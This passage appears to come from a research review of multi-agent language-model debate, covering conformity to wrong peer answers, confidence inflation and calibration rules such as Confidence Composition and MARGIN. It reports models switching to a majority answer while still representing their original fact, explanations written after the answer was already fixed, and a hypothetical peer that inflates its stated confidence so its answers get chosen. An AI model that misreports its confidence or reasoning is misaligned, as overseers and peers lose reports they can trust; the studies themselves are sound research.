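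The researchers also varied how one peer presented a wrong answer, using 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, and 87.0% of the time when the peer added a plausible but wrong argument. Adding the argument also raised adoption from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. These results are less encouraging than Zhao and colleagues' result, but the wrong arguments here came with a stated answer, and GPT-5.4 had written them to be plausible.

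It is easier to predict whether a copy will adopt a peer's answer than whether it should. A formula based on the initial answers predicted adoptions with an AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.66 for harmful adoptions. Urging independence in the 20% of copies most likely to switch reduced both harmful and helpful adoptions, with no clear change in accuracy. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with scripted peers.

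### Decisions made before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues compared debate with reflection in teams of three copies of the same model, using 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety. They also tested when a model settles on its new answer by making it choose an option after it had read its peers' messages but before it wrote any reasoning. They then checked whether this choice matched the answer it gave after reasoning in full. The first two rows of the table cover only answers that changed.

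| Result | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer already fixed before reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| New answer already fixed before reasoning, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy of debate compared with the initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

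In about half to two-thirds of the answer changes during debate, the model had settled on its new answer before it wrote an explanation. Delay alone does not account for this, since the gap between debate and reflection on Qwen stayed at about 47 points when the researchers inserted neutral filler before the forced choice.

An explanation that a model writes after reading a peer's response is therefore weak evidence that it checked the peer's argument. The model may still have checked it, since it processes the argument as it reads and could detect an error then. Peers' reasoning did influence answers. When Qwen saw only a peer's answer, the log-odds of that answer relative to Qwen's previous one rose by 0.59. When it saw the reasoning without the final-answer line, they rose by 1.31. But reasoning usually reveals which answer it supports, so this difference does not show how much of the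 influence came from the quality of the argument.

### Unanimity and effective independent voters

Debate made the teams slightly more accurate than their initial votes, though Llama's gain was within the margin of error. The comparison covers only questions where every answer was readable. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have raised the apparent gain to about three points, because most of them came in the first round.

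The share of unanimous wrong answers rose much more. After three rounds, all three copies of Llama agreed on the same wrong answer on 19.2% of questions, compared with 11.8% after reflection. When the initial majority was wrong, all three copies ended the debate on that answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

When a debate began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimously, the copies usually settled on the original majority answer (73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model). For Qwen, the figure was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so most of its unanimous wrong answers in these debates had been the majority answer from the start.

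Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as the number of effective independent voters. They score each copy as right or wrong on every question and calculate the correlation ρ between the copies' scores. For three copies:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

This is the earlier formula for partly dependent sources with n = 3. The result is three if the copies make mistakes independently and one if they are always right or wrong together.

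On questions where the copies initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to correlations of at least 0.90. Twelve rounds of reflection left between 1.70 and 2.10 effective voters, which corresponds to correlations between about 0.2 and 0.4.

When the number of effective voters is low, it is dangerous to treat agreement among three copies as three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time on two-option questions. If three independent copies agree, the probability that they are right is 98.5%, but it is still 80% if they always succeed or fail together. A low number of effective voters is not harmful in itself, since the copies would also count as a single voter if the one that was right persuaded the other two in every debate.

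Long debates can also make agreement nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. After twelve rounds, Qwen's copies agreed on 99.3% of all questions. Their initial answers are more informative because the copies gave them before reading one another's. None of the live debates in these studies used the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models lose their independence as quickly.

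### What a model still represents after giving way

A model that joins the majority may have been persuaded, or it may only have changed its stated answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of the model's original reasoning in its internal activity. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, the model must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. It first answers Madrid. Three scripted peers then all answer Rome, and nobody mentions Spain or Italy.

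As the model begins its second answer, the researchers decode its activity into a ranking of the tokens it is poised to produce. They measure how often the original intermediate fact, here Spain, ranks in the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, then subtract the rate for an unrelated fact of the same kind. A score of 0 means the original fact appears no more often than the unrelated one. In a second version, they hide the model's first answer. The scores in the table cover only cases where the model gave in.

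| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer visible | Score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Three of the models clearly represented the original fact while giving the majority's answer, and Llama did so when its first answer was hidden. Hiding a model's first answer also made three of the models adopt the majority's answer more often, especially Qwen3.5-4B. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B with an adviser. A protocol that omits a model's earlier answers can therefore increase agreement without adding evidence.

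A model can represent a fact without believing the answer that follows from it. The scores remained positive even when the models had never given a first answer, so the question alone can be enough to make a model represent Spain. The models that switched to their peers' answer, Italy in this example, also represented the fact behind it more often than an unrelated fact. Both facts could therefore be active without indicating which answer the model would keep.

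Ni and Zou tested whether the original fact could still affect the answer by strengthening its representation in models that had given in to the majority. At the most effective setting, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. Strengthening the original fact had no clear effect on Gemma or Llama. The Qwen results are therefore the best evidence that a model can join the majority while still being able to use the fact behind its original answer.

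A low score does not show that a model was persuaded, either. In another test, a coordinator ordered every model to report a particular answer regardless of what it believed. Scores for the original fact fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other three, although nobody had argued against that fact. A model following an order may never work out its own answer, in which case there is no trace of that answer to find.

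The researchers also ran live debates between three copies of each model. They used the internal signal to infer which proposed answer each copy favored, then took a vote on the inferred answers. For all four models, this vote was no more accurate after one round of debate than a vote on the stated answers. For Qwen3.6-27B, the vote on inferred answers was right 70% of the time, and the vote on stated answers was right 78% of the time.

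## What live debate does to confidence

Debaters that state their confidence usually restate it every round, so a model can have two confidence figures from the same peer, one from before the discussion and one from after it. The later figure deserves more weight only if the discussion made the peer's confidence a better guide to whether its answer is right. This could happen because the peer has since read other answers and had a chance to find its own mistakes, but in several studies it did not.

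### Rising confidence

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields. The teams typically had three to seven open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most tasks, each model answered alone, then read its peers' answers, confidence and explanations over up to four more rounds. Average confidence rose by 5.54 points in debates that ended with the right answer and by 10.49 points in those that ended with a wrong one. In the final round, it was 93.10 when the answer was right and 89.34 when it was wrong.

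A rise in confidence can be justified, because these debates usually stopped once the models agreed, and agreement should raise confidence if the models make their mistakes independently. The larger rise in debates that ended wrong may reflect lower starting confidence or differences in debate length. Subtracting the gains from the final averages gives first-round confidence of about 88 in the debates that ended right and 79 in those that ended wrong, so the second group had more room to rise. Both groups covered roughly half of the distance to 100 (45% and 50%). Debates that ended after one round had no time for a rise, and 82.1% of them were right. If the averages include these debates, the gains in longer debates were about 9.1 points for those that ended right and 11.7 for those that ended wrong, which are much closer together. Pitre and colleagues do not compare these gains with a reflection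 control, so some of the rise could come from answering repeatedly.

A contest with one winner makes overconfidence easier to detect, because nobody has to know the right answer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They assigned each model a side, and the model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The average rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or more.

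Two such estimates cannot both be right if they rest on the same information, because the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. If one side has a 75% chance, the other has 25%, and the other side's estimate of 75% is 50 points too high. The debaters' information did differ slightly, because each had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so in a single debate both could reasonably think they were somewhat ahead. But this difference cannot explain why the estimates averaged 83.3%. Half of all debaters win, whoever the judge is, so calibrated estimates must average 50% over many debates.

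Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt said the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. But these figures measure confidence in winning, and a model can expect to win with an argument for something false.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones after a debate

In deciding whether to defer, how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones matters more than its level, because a calibration map can correct the level. In the debates run by Pitre and colleagues, the gap in average confidence between debates with right and wrong final answers shrank from about 8.7 points to 3.8. These are the team's final answers, so a "wrong" debate can include a model that was right.

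Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how much higher average confidence was in right answers than in wrong ones, using individual answers from their teams of ten copies. They compared debate with a reflection control and with a third condition, in which the models read solutions to unrelated problems instead of their peers' solutions. The table shows the gap in points after the last round on GSM-Hard, which consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult MMLU subjects.

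| Model and test | Reflection | Unrelated solutions | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 4.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The gap was narrower after debate than after reflection in all six comparisons. Including unrelated solutions in the prompt also narrowed it, sometimes more than debate did, so the extra text may be enough to narrow the gap, whether or not it is persuasive.

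Debating with peers did not make these models much more confident. Average confidence after debate was within 1.6 points of average confidence after reflection, largely because it was near the maximum from the start. Depending on the model, between 78.5% and 95.6% of first-round confidence scores were exactly 100. The worst case was Ministral on GSM-Hard. Compared with reflection, debate more than halved the share of its answers that were right, from 37.3% to 14.4%, but its average confidence was almost the same, at 97.9 after reflection and 98.1 after debate.

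Before debate, the gap between a model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones was 1.6 points for Qwen, 4.6 for Ministral and 1.7 for Llama. These first-round figures appear to come from GSM-Hard. If they do, only Ministral's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well after debate, while Qwen's and Llama's became more informative, though less so than after solo reflection.

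### Judges whose confidence fell

Confidence moved the other way in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and panels of three or seven other models judged which statement was true. A prompt gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and the others a false one, to create disagreement. Each judge stated its confidence before the debate, after reading it, and after discussing it with the other judges. The table covers the panels that did not have to reach a consensus.

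| Panel | Confidence before the debate | After reading it | After discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 81.6 | 50.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 48.1% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 85.0 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 63.1% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 85.4 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 64.3% |

Across all the panels Carro and colleagues tested, reading the debate lowered average confidence by 3.3 to 4.7 points, and discussion restored 0.5 to 1.6 points.

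This conflicts less with the earlier studies than it first appears. Confidence fell when judges read two opposing cases, but it rose again when they discussed the question with each other, which is the closest counterpart to a multi-agent debate. Almost all of that rise came from judges who held the false belief, whose confidence increased by 1.7 to 3.5 points. The change for judges who held the true belief was between −0.7 and +0.4 points.

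A judge's role also differs from a debater's. The judges had no case to win, and every debate gave them a full argument against whatever they believed. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters read opposing arguments too, but had to write rebuttals. In the teams run by Pitre and colleagues, most of a model's peers might already agree with it.

Prompts had a large effect on both falls and rises in confidence. Carro and colleagues' belief prompt told judges to revise their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Without an assigned belief, average confidence changed by only −0.1 to +0.8 points in GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by only 1.4 in Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the fall in the panels therefore seems to depend on that prompt. When Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to consider why their opponent could win, confidence rose by only 3.05 points, compared with 10 to 11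 in most of their other debates. Such instructions add no evidence about who is right, so a change in stated confidence can reflect the prompt's wording as much as the discussion.

Lower confidence was not more informative either. After discussion, the AUROC of the judges' confidence was 0.44 and 0.48 in the two sizes of same-model panel, slightly worse than chance, and 0.59 and 0.61 in the mixed panels. Confidence mostly followed the assigned belief. A judge with a false belief tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which cancelled out the useful pattern among judges with a true belief.

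The false belief took hold less often in the mixed panels, but this may not be because they used different models, since their judges also had different demographic personas. Group make-up is also a poor explanation for the rise that Pitre and colleagues found, because their averages combine mixed and same-model teams. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Rising confidence can be justified. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges who read a debate became more confident, from 58.2 to 67.9 on average, and more accurate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. When they instead questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, their average confidence rose further, from 57.4 to 73.4, but their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The size of a rise in confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the person has learned anything.

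### Showing debaters one another's confidence

Pitre et al. and Bertalanič and Fortuna showed models their peers' confidence, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of the answers and arguments. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, showed models their peers' confidence in only some debates. Three models debated puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. The models worked out each character's role from the characters' statements, discussing one character at a time.

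Showing confidence raised the share of correctly identified roles by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (standard error 1.7) and agreement by 2.5 points (standard error 1.5). Neither effect was statistically significant, but the results are also consistent with a gain of about five points in either.

The choice of models may explain why sharing stated confidence helped so little. The team consisted of GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Wu and colleagues rated as strong, medium and weak at these puzzles. All three had medium average confidence, so their stated confidence gave little indication of which model to trust. It might have helped more if the strongest model had also been the most confident. The models could also read one another's arguments in both conditions, so stated confidence added less information.

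In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between copies of the same model, the average stated chance of winning rose from 63.5% to 74.2% even when the debaters could see each other's numbers, almost exactly as it did when the numbers were private. A debater that expects to win has good reason to move back towards 50% when it sees that an identical opponent also expects to win, but these models became more overconfident on average. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement but not changes in confidence, so their experiment does not show whether seeing an opponent's number raises a debater's confidence.

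### Confidence before and after contact

A peer's first stated confidence reflects what it worked out alone, and its later one also includes what it took from the discussion. Suppose a peer gives treaty B a probability of 70% before a discussion and 80% after it, and both figures are calibrated. A model with no evidence of its own should use the 80%, because it already includes the evidence behind the 70%. In log-odds, the peer went from 0.85 to 1.39, so the discussion added only 0.54. Adding the log-odds of both figures together would give 90%, which counts the peer's original evidence twice.

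Even that difference may contain nothing new for a model that took part in the debate. Suppose two models each start at 70% for B, on independent evidence and with no shared prior. Each reads the other's figure and correctly moves to 84%. If the first model then combines its peer's 84% with its own as if it were new evidence, it reaches 97%, although neither model has found any. The peer's 84% already includes the first model's original 70%. The first model should combine the two original figures once, and move again only for something new, such as a document the peer found or an error it pointed out.

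An outsider who combined the two reports of 84% would make the same mistake as the listener in Easwaran and colleagues' example. Using the first-round figures avoids this problem. From the final figures alone, the outsider can't tell how much the models influenced each other.

Track records also need to be kept separate for each condition. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's average confidence was about 98 after both reflection and debate, but its accuracy was 37% after reflection and 14% after debate. A calibration map fitted to one condition would therefore be badly wrong for the other. A useful record stores each confidence figure with the round it came from and the messages the peer had read by then. A rule for combining models can then use the first figure, the later one, or a weighting fitted to past results, without treating the two as independent evidence.

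## Trials of rules that weigh models from outside

A model in a debate has to judge its own answer alongside its peers', usually without knowing how often any of them is right. Some researchers therefore use a separate program to decide. The program learns from past questions how accurate each model is and how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy, then applies the same rule to every new disagreement. The program also has no answer of its own to favor, whereas the models that Batra and colleagues tested favored responses labeled as their own.

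The program has two drawbacks. It works with answers and numbers, so it cannot detect that one model made an arithmetic mistake. It also needs past questions with known answers, or some substitute for them.

### Confidence Composition step by step

Elahi and colleagues tested such a program on pairs of models. Each model answers alone, reads the other's answer and reasoning once, and answers again. The program then takes four steps:

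1. It converts each confidence figure into a probability of being right, using a formula fitted to that model's past results.
2. It keeps a model's second answer only if the log-odds of the model's confidence rose by more than a fitted threshold. Otherwise it goes back to the first answer.
3. If the two remaining answers agree, it adds their log-odds. If they differ, it chooses the more confident answer and subtracts the other answer's log-odds.
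4. It multiplies the result by a discount between 0 and 1, also fitted to past results, because the two models' answers are not independent.

In the treaty example, suppose the second step leaves calibrated figures of 70% for A and 90% for B. The third step then gives 79% for B, as before, or 1.35 in log-odds. Multiplying by a discount of 0.65 lowers this to 0.88, or 71%. If both models had chosen B, their log-odds would add up to 3.04, or 95%, and the discount would lower this to 88%.

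The trial used 14 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested six pairs on each of five datasets. The main measure, AUARC (the area under the accuracy-rejection curve), shows how well confidence ranks answers by averaging the accuracy of those that remain as the least confident ones are dropped. The table gives results for stated confidence, in points relative to the better single model. F1 is a score close to accuracy.

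| Dataset | AUARC, plain debate | AUARC, Confidence Composition | F1, plain debate | F1, Confidence Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −1.5 | +7.6 | −4.8 | +0.5 |
| VAST (an author's stance) | −2.2 | +7.8 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| EZStance (an author's stance) | −5.1 | +2.7 | −8.2 | −0.9 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | −8.4 | +1.4 | −3.3 | +3.4 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | +8.4 | +4.0 | +4.4 | +3.4 |

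The program improved the ranking on all five datasets but changed accuracy much less, so its main benefit was showing which answers to doubt. In a stricter comparison, against debate held only when the first answers differed, the program had the better AUARC in 27 of 30 pairs, with a median gain of 2.2 points.

Elahi and colleagues got most of the benefit without a debate. When they combined only the calibrated first answers, the median AUARC was 0.45 points lower with stated confidence and 0.08 points lower with token probabilities, and only the first difference was statistically significant. For these models, a program could get nearly the same result with far less computation by collecting two independent answers.

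### What one discount can and cannot correct

The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. With stated confidence, it reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063 but did not change the chosen answers. Two models that agree leave only one answer to choose, and if they disagree, multiplying both log-odds by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger.

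If the discount corrected only for dependence, 0.65 would correspond to a correlation of 0.54 between the two models, by the earlier formula for partly dependent sources. But the discount also has to correct for the disagreement rule's assumption that one of the two answers is right, because both can be wrong on a four-option question.

A single discount also fails when shared errors should increase trust in the better model. In the earlier table, shared errors lowered the chance that an agreed answer was right from 90% to 81%, and a discount of 0.66 matches that drop exactly. But when the models disagreed, shared errors raised the stronger model's chance of being right from 63% to 75%, while the same discount would lower it to 59%.

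Giving each model its own weight can fix this, and it can also change which answer wins. Suppose the stronger model gives answer A 70% and the weaker one gives answer B 75%. In log-odds, those are 0.85 and 1.10, so B wins if both are discounted by the same factor. If the stronger model's weight is 0.9 and the weaker one's is 0.5, A wins by 0.76 to 0.55.

Elahi and colleagues tested a more flexible rule of this kind, which fits a separate weight to each model's answer before and after debate. Its results were less consistent. With stated confidence, it gave the best ranking on MMLU, 12.5 points above the better single model, but fell about 2.5 points below that model on both stance datasets.

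### Showing calibrated confidence to the debaters

A program can also correct the confidence figures and let the debaters use them. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, built such a system, called ConfMAD. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 on four benchmarks. Each model received the other's reasoning, answer and confidence, with an instruction to pay special attention to the confidence. After two rounds, the system took the more confident model's answer.

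Across the eight combinations, accuracy averaged 72.7% without stated confidence, 75.1% with uncalibrated stated confidence and 76.3% after calibration, so about two-thirds of the improvement came before calibration. But on BIGGSM, a set of long calculations, Phi-4 alone did better than the calibrated debate, scoring 76.0% against 73.0%.

Part of the gain could come from the final choice, because without confidence the system picked at random if the two models still disagreed. But the individual models' final answers also improved in all 16 cases, from an average of 72.4% to 75.6%.

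Calibration matters here because it puts two models' confidence on the same scale. Lin and Hooi took MMLU questions on which GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed and one of them was right, and measured each model's confidence from token probabilities. Before the debate, the right model was the more confident one in 60.8% of cases without calibration and 66.8% with it. After one round of debate, the figures were 27.3% and 57.5%. These percentages exclude ties, so they cover different sets of questions, and the 27.3% comes from only 99 cases. Still, calibrated confidence was a better guide to which model was right before the debate than after one round.

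Elahi and colleagues' comparisons included ConfMAD's rule for choosing the final answer but not the rest of ConfMAD, so their results do not show which system is better.

### Updating the record while the system runs

A correction fitted once can become outdated. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a program that updates the correction after every checked answer. The program sorts each model's answers into three bands of stated confidence and keeps running averages of accuracy and confidence in each band. Each new answer counts for 4% of its band's averages, so they mostly reflect the last 25 or so answers in that band.

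Suppose a model's answers in the top confidence band average 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. The program multiplies the model's next confidence figure in that band by 0.60/0.90, so 90% becomes 60%. If that answer is wrong, the band's average accuracy falls to 57.6%, and the program lowers the next 90% to 57.6%. When a band contains few answers, the program relies mainly on the model's overall ratio of accuracy to confidence. It then adds up the corrected confidence figures for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

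Armstrong tested MARGIN on nine open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, when their tasks changed from the short programming problems of HumanEval to the much harder ones of BigCodeBench. On the new problems, the models' raw confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.668. MARGIN reduced it to 0.130, and the best of five other updating methods reduced it to 0.153. When the tasks changed from science questions to harder business questions, MARGIN reduced ECE from 0.187 to 0.029, but its lead over the best alternative was too small to be clear.

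Better calibration also improved the choice of answers. In a larger pool of 18 models tested on BigCodeBench, those that stated higher average confidence tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.69. When just one of two models was right, it was the more confident one only 42.4% of the time. MARGIN raised this to 63.4%, and the share of problems on which the system chose a working program rose from 13.9% to 27.9%. The 13.9% figure depends partly on how the system broke its many ties. With random tie-breaking, the gain was 12.8 points instead of 14.0.

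These gains are relative to weighting by raw confidence. Armstrong did not compare the pool with its best single model, so the experiment does not show that combining 18 answers is better than asking the strongest model alone.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Both of these programs learn from questions with known answers, but *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's reliability only from how the models agree and disagree. Its method adapts one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at each model's reliability, estimates which answers are probably right, and then re-estimates each model's reliability from how often it supports those answers. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. Models that often support the probable answers get more weight on new questions, and a model that does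 worse than chance gets a negative weight.

The trial used nine open models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions. The method used the spread of each model's answers over eight samples rather than stated confidence.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% |
| Equal weights on each model's spread of answers | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weights from known answers | 76.2% |
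| Weights from agreement alone (the "jury") | 76.9% |

The jury did about as well as the same rule with weights set from known answers. Most of the jury's lead over the best single model came from GSM8K, where that model was weak and others were stronger.

The jury's confidence was far too high. It averaged 0.991, or odds of about 110 to 1 that an answer is right, but accuracy was 76.9%, or odds of about 3 to 1. The calculation treats the models as independent and each of their eight samples as separate evidence, although the models shared wrong answers more often than independent models would. As with the discount in Confidence Composition, overcounting all the evidence by the same factor inflates confidence without changing which answer wins. Correcting the jury's confidence so that another model could rely on it would normally require known answers.

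Agreement within the jury can also be a misleading sign of which models are reliable. If several models make the same mistakes, their wrong answers match and they appear reliable, while a more accurate model that disagrees with them appears unreliable. Rozza and colleagues tried accounting for shared errors in their model, but this slightly lowered accuracy.

### Asking another model only when in doubt

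A cascade is a simpler arrangement that developers use to reduce computing costs. A small model answers first, and the system passes the question to a larger model only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. This is also a form of deference, but it depends only on the small model's confidence, because the system decides before the larger model answers.

A small model's low confidence doesn't by itself justify passing a question to a larger model, which may do no better. If the small model has a 40% chance of being right and the larger one 35%, passing the question on uses more compute and lowers accuracy. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) therefore estimate both models' chances of being right. A tiny third model reads only the question and predicts how reliable the larger model's answer would be. A classifier combines this prediction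 with signals from the small model's internal layers to find questions that the small model would get wrong and the larger one right. With Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, this method cut the number of questions passed on by up to 42.5%.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, by Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to debate. A lead model answers alone, and the system accepts the answer if its token probabilities show little uncertainty. Otherwise, the system gives the lead model input from one peer at a time, first a critic and then a supporter, and stops once the lead model's uncertainty is low enough. The system matched the performance of full debates while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model.

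Both arrangements miss confident mistakes, since a wrong answer given with high confidence never triggers a request for help. They also need signals from inside the model. Stated confidence could replace these signals, but it would be a poor trigger for a model whose stated confidence is almost always 90% or more.

### Confident senders and herding

All of these rules give more weight to confident models. This can be dangerous if the models keep exchanging messages, because a confident sender makes its peers more confident, and they then send its belief back. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues simulated this problem in *The Cost of Consensus*, which has the same main title as Bertalanič and Fortuna's study of debate.

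The simulation used four simple search programs, not language models. The programs looked for a target on a grid of 2,500 cells, and each kept a probability for every cell. The more concentrated a sender's probabilities were, the more weight its message received. A run succeeded if three of the four programs reached the target within 200 steps.

| Messages | Runs that succeeded | Runs that failed with the programs in agreement |
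|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 0% |
| Best guess, at every step | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Five likeliest cells, at every step | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Five likeliest cells, only after the sender's certainty changed | 70.5% | 2.4% |

When the programs sent messages at every step, they closely agreed at the end of every failed run, even though they gave almost no weight to the target's true location. One therefore could not tell from their agreement whether a search had found the target. When they sent messages only after their certainty had changed noticeably, they sent over 98% fewer messages and rarely failed while closely agreeing.

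The last two rows of the table use the same weighting, so giving confident senders more weight does not cause much herding by itself. The weighting becomes harmful when the programs count the same evidence repeatedly. Farr and colleagues did not test constant messages with equal weights, so the simulation does not show how much of the herding came from the weighting.

### When outside rules fail

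The most common problem is probably a shortage of questions with known answers. If a model was right on 40 of its last 50 answers at some confidence level, its true accuracy there could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. In log-odds, that range is 0.8 to 2.3, which is wide enough to reverse many decisions. Elahi and colleagues had between 195 and 2,354 questions per dataset for fitting, and users of a real system may have far fewer.

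A system that checks only the answers it chooses gets little information about the models whose answers it rejects. When Armstrong limited feedback in this way after the move to BigCodeBench, MARGIN's ECE rose by 0.30 to 0.34. Checking a random sample of the rejected answers might help, but Armstrong did not test this.

A model's past record is misleading when the kind of question changes. Elahi et al. and Lin and Hooi fitted and tested their corrections on the same datasets, so their results are little evidence of how the corrections would handle such a change. MARGIN can adapt, but only if someone supplies correct answers to the new questions and it gives recent answers enough weight. When each new answer counted for 0.5% of the average instead of 4%, its ECE after the switch from HumanEval to BigCodeBench was 0.47.

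A new version of a model creates a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were about equally accurate on ConfidenceBench, but the older version's ECE was about twice as high, so a correction fitted to it would not suit the newer one. Starting a fresh record has a drawback too. When MARGIN started on BigCodeBench with no history, four of the five other methods were better calibrated. None of these trials included a change of model version partway through.

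A peer may also gain from having its answer chosen, for instance if its developer earns money for each accepted answer. Suppose its answers at 95% confidence have been right 94% of the time, and it starts to claim 95% for answers that are right only 60% of the time. A fixed correction would still treat them as 94% reliable. A running average like MARGIN's would, on average, lower its estimate of their accuracy to 72% after 25 such answers and 64% after 50, if someone checked them all. Either correction would miss a peer that exaggerated only once, on an important question. Armstrong's models never learned how the program used their confidence, so they could not exploit it.

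## Trials of training models to weigh their peers

A program can combine models' answers without changing the models, but training could help a model respond well to a peer in any conversation, with or without such a program. Training can target three skills: stating honest confidence, reading a peer's confidence and judging a peer's argument. A model can have one of these without the others. For example, if a model honestly states 60% confidence but its peers treat 60% and 95% alike, they gain nothing from the number. A model that can check a peer's argument may not need the peer's confidence. The following trials used open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and none trained a frontier model.

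### Balancing resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced persuasion-balanced training. They built examples of good and bad persuasion from conversations about trivia questions:

1. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each answer a question alone.
2. They take turns replying, up to a limit of four turns. At each turn, the model writes several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, to appeal to emotion, to agree whenever possible or never to change its answer. The alternatives form a tree of possible conversations.
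3. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it.
4. The researchers pair alternative replies that give different answers at the same place in the conversation. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

In one example, a peer suggests Paul McCartney when the right answer is Shirley Bassey. A reply that keeps Bassey as the answer scores well because it leads to more right answers later. Pairs that reward keeping a right answer were more common than pairs that reward accepting a correction, so the researchers discarded some of the first kind to balance the two.

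One trial compared balanced training with training on only one kind of pair. In half of the test conversations, a peer challenged a right answer with a wrong one, and in the other half, a peer corrected a wrong answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, resistance | Llama 3.1 8B, receptivity | Llama 3.1 70B, resistance | Llama 3.1 70B, receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
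| Acceptance only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training on resistance alone made both models very hard to correct. It did not make the 70B model more resistant, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training raised the sum of the 70B model's two rates from 116.0% to 149.1%, so the model became much better at choosing when to switch. The prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested mostly raised one rate while lowering the other.

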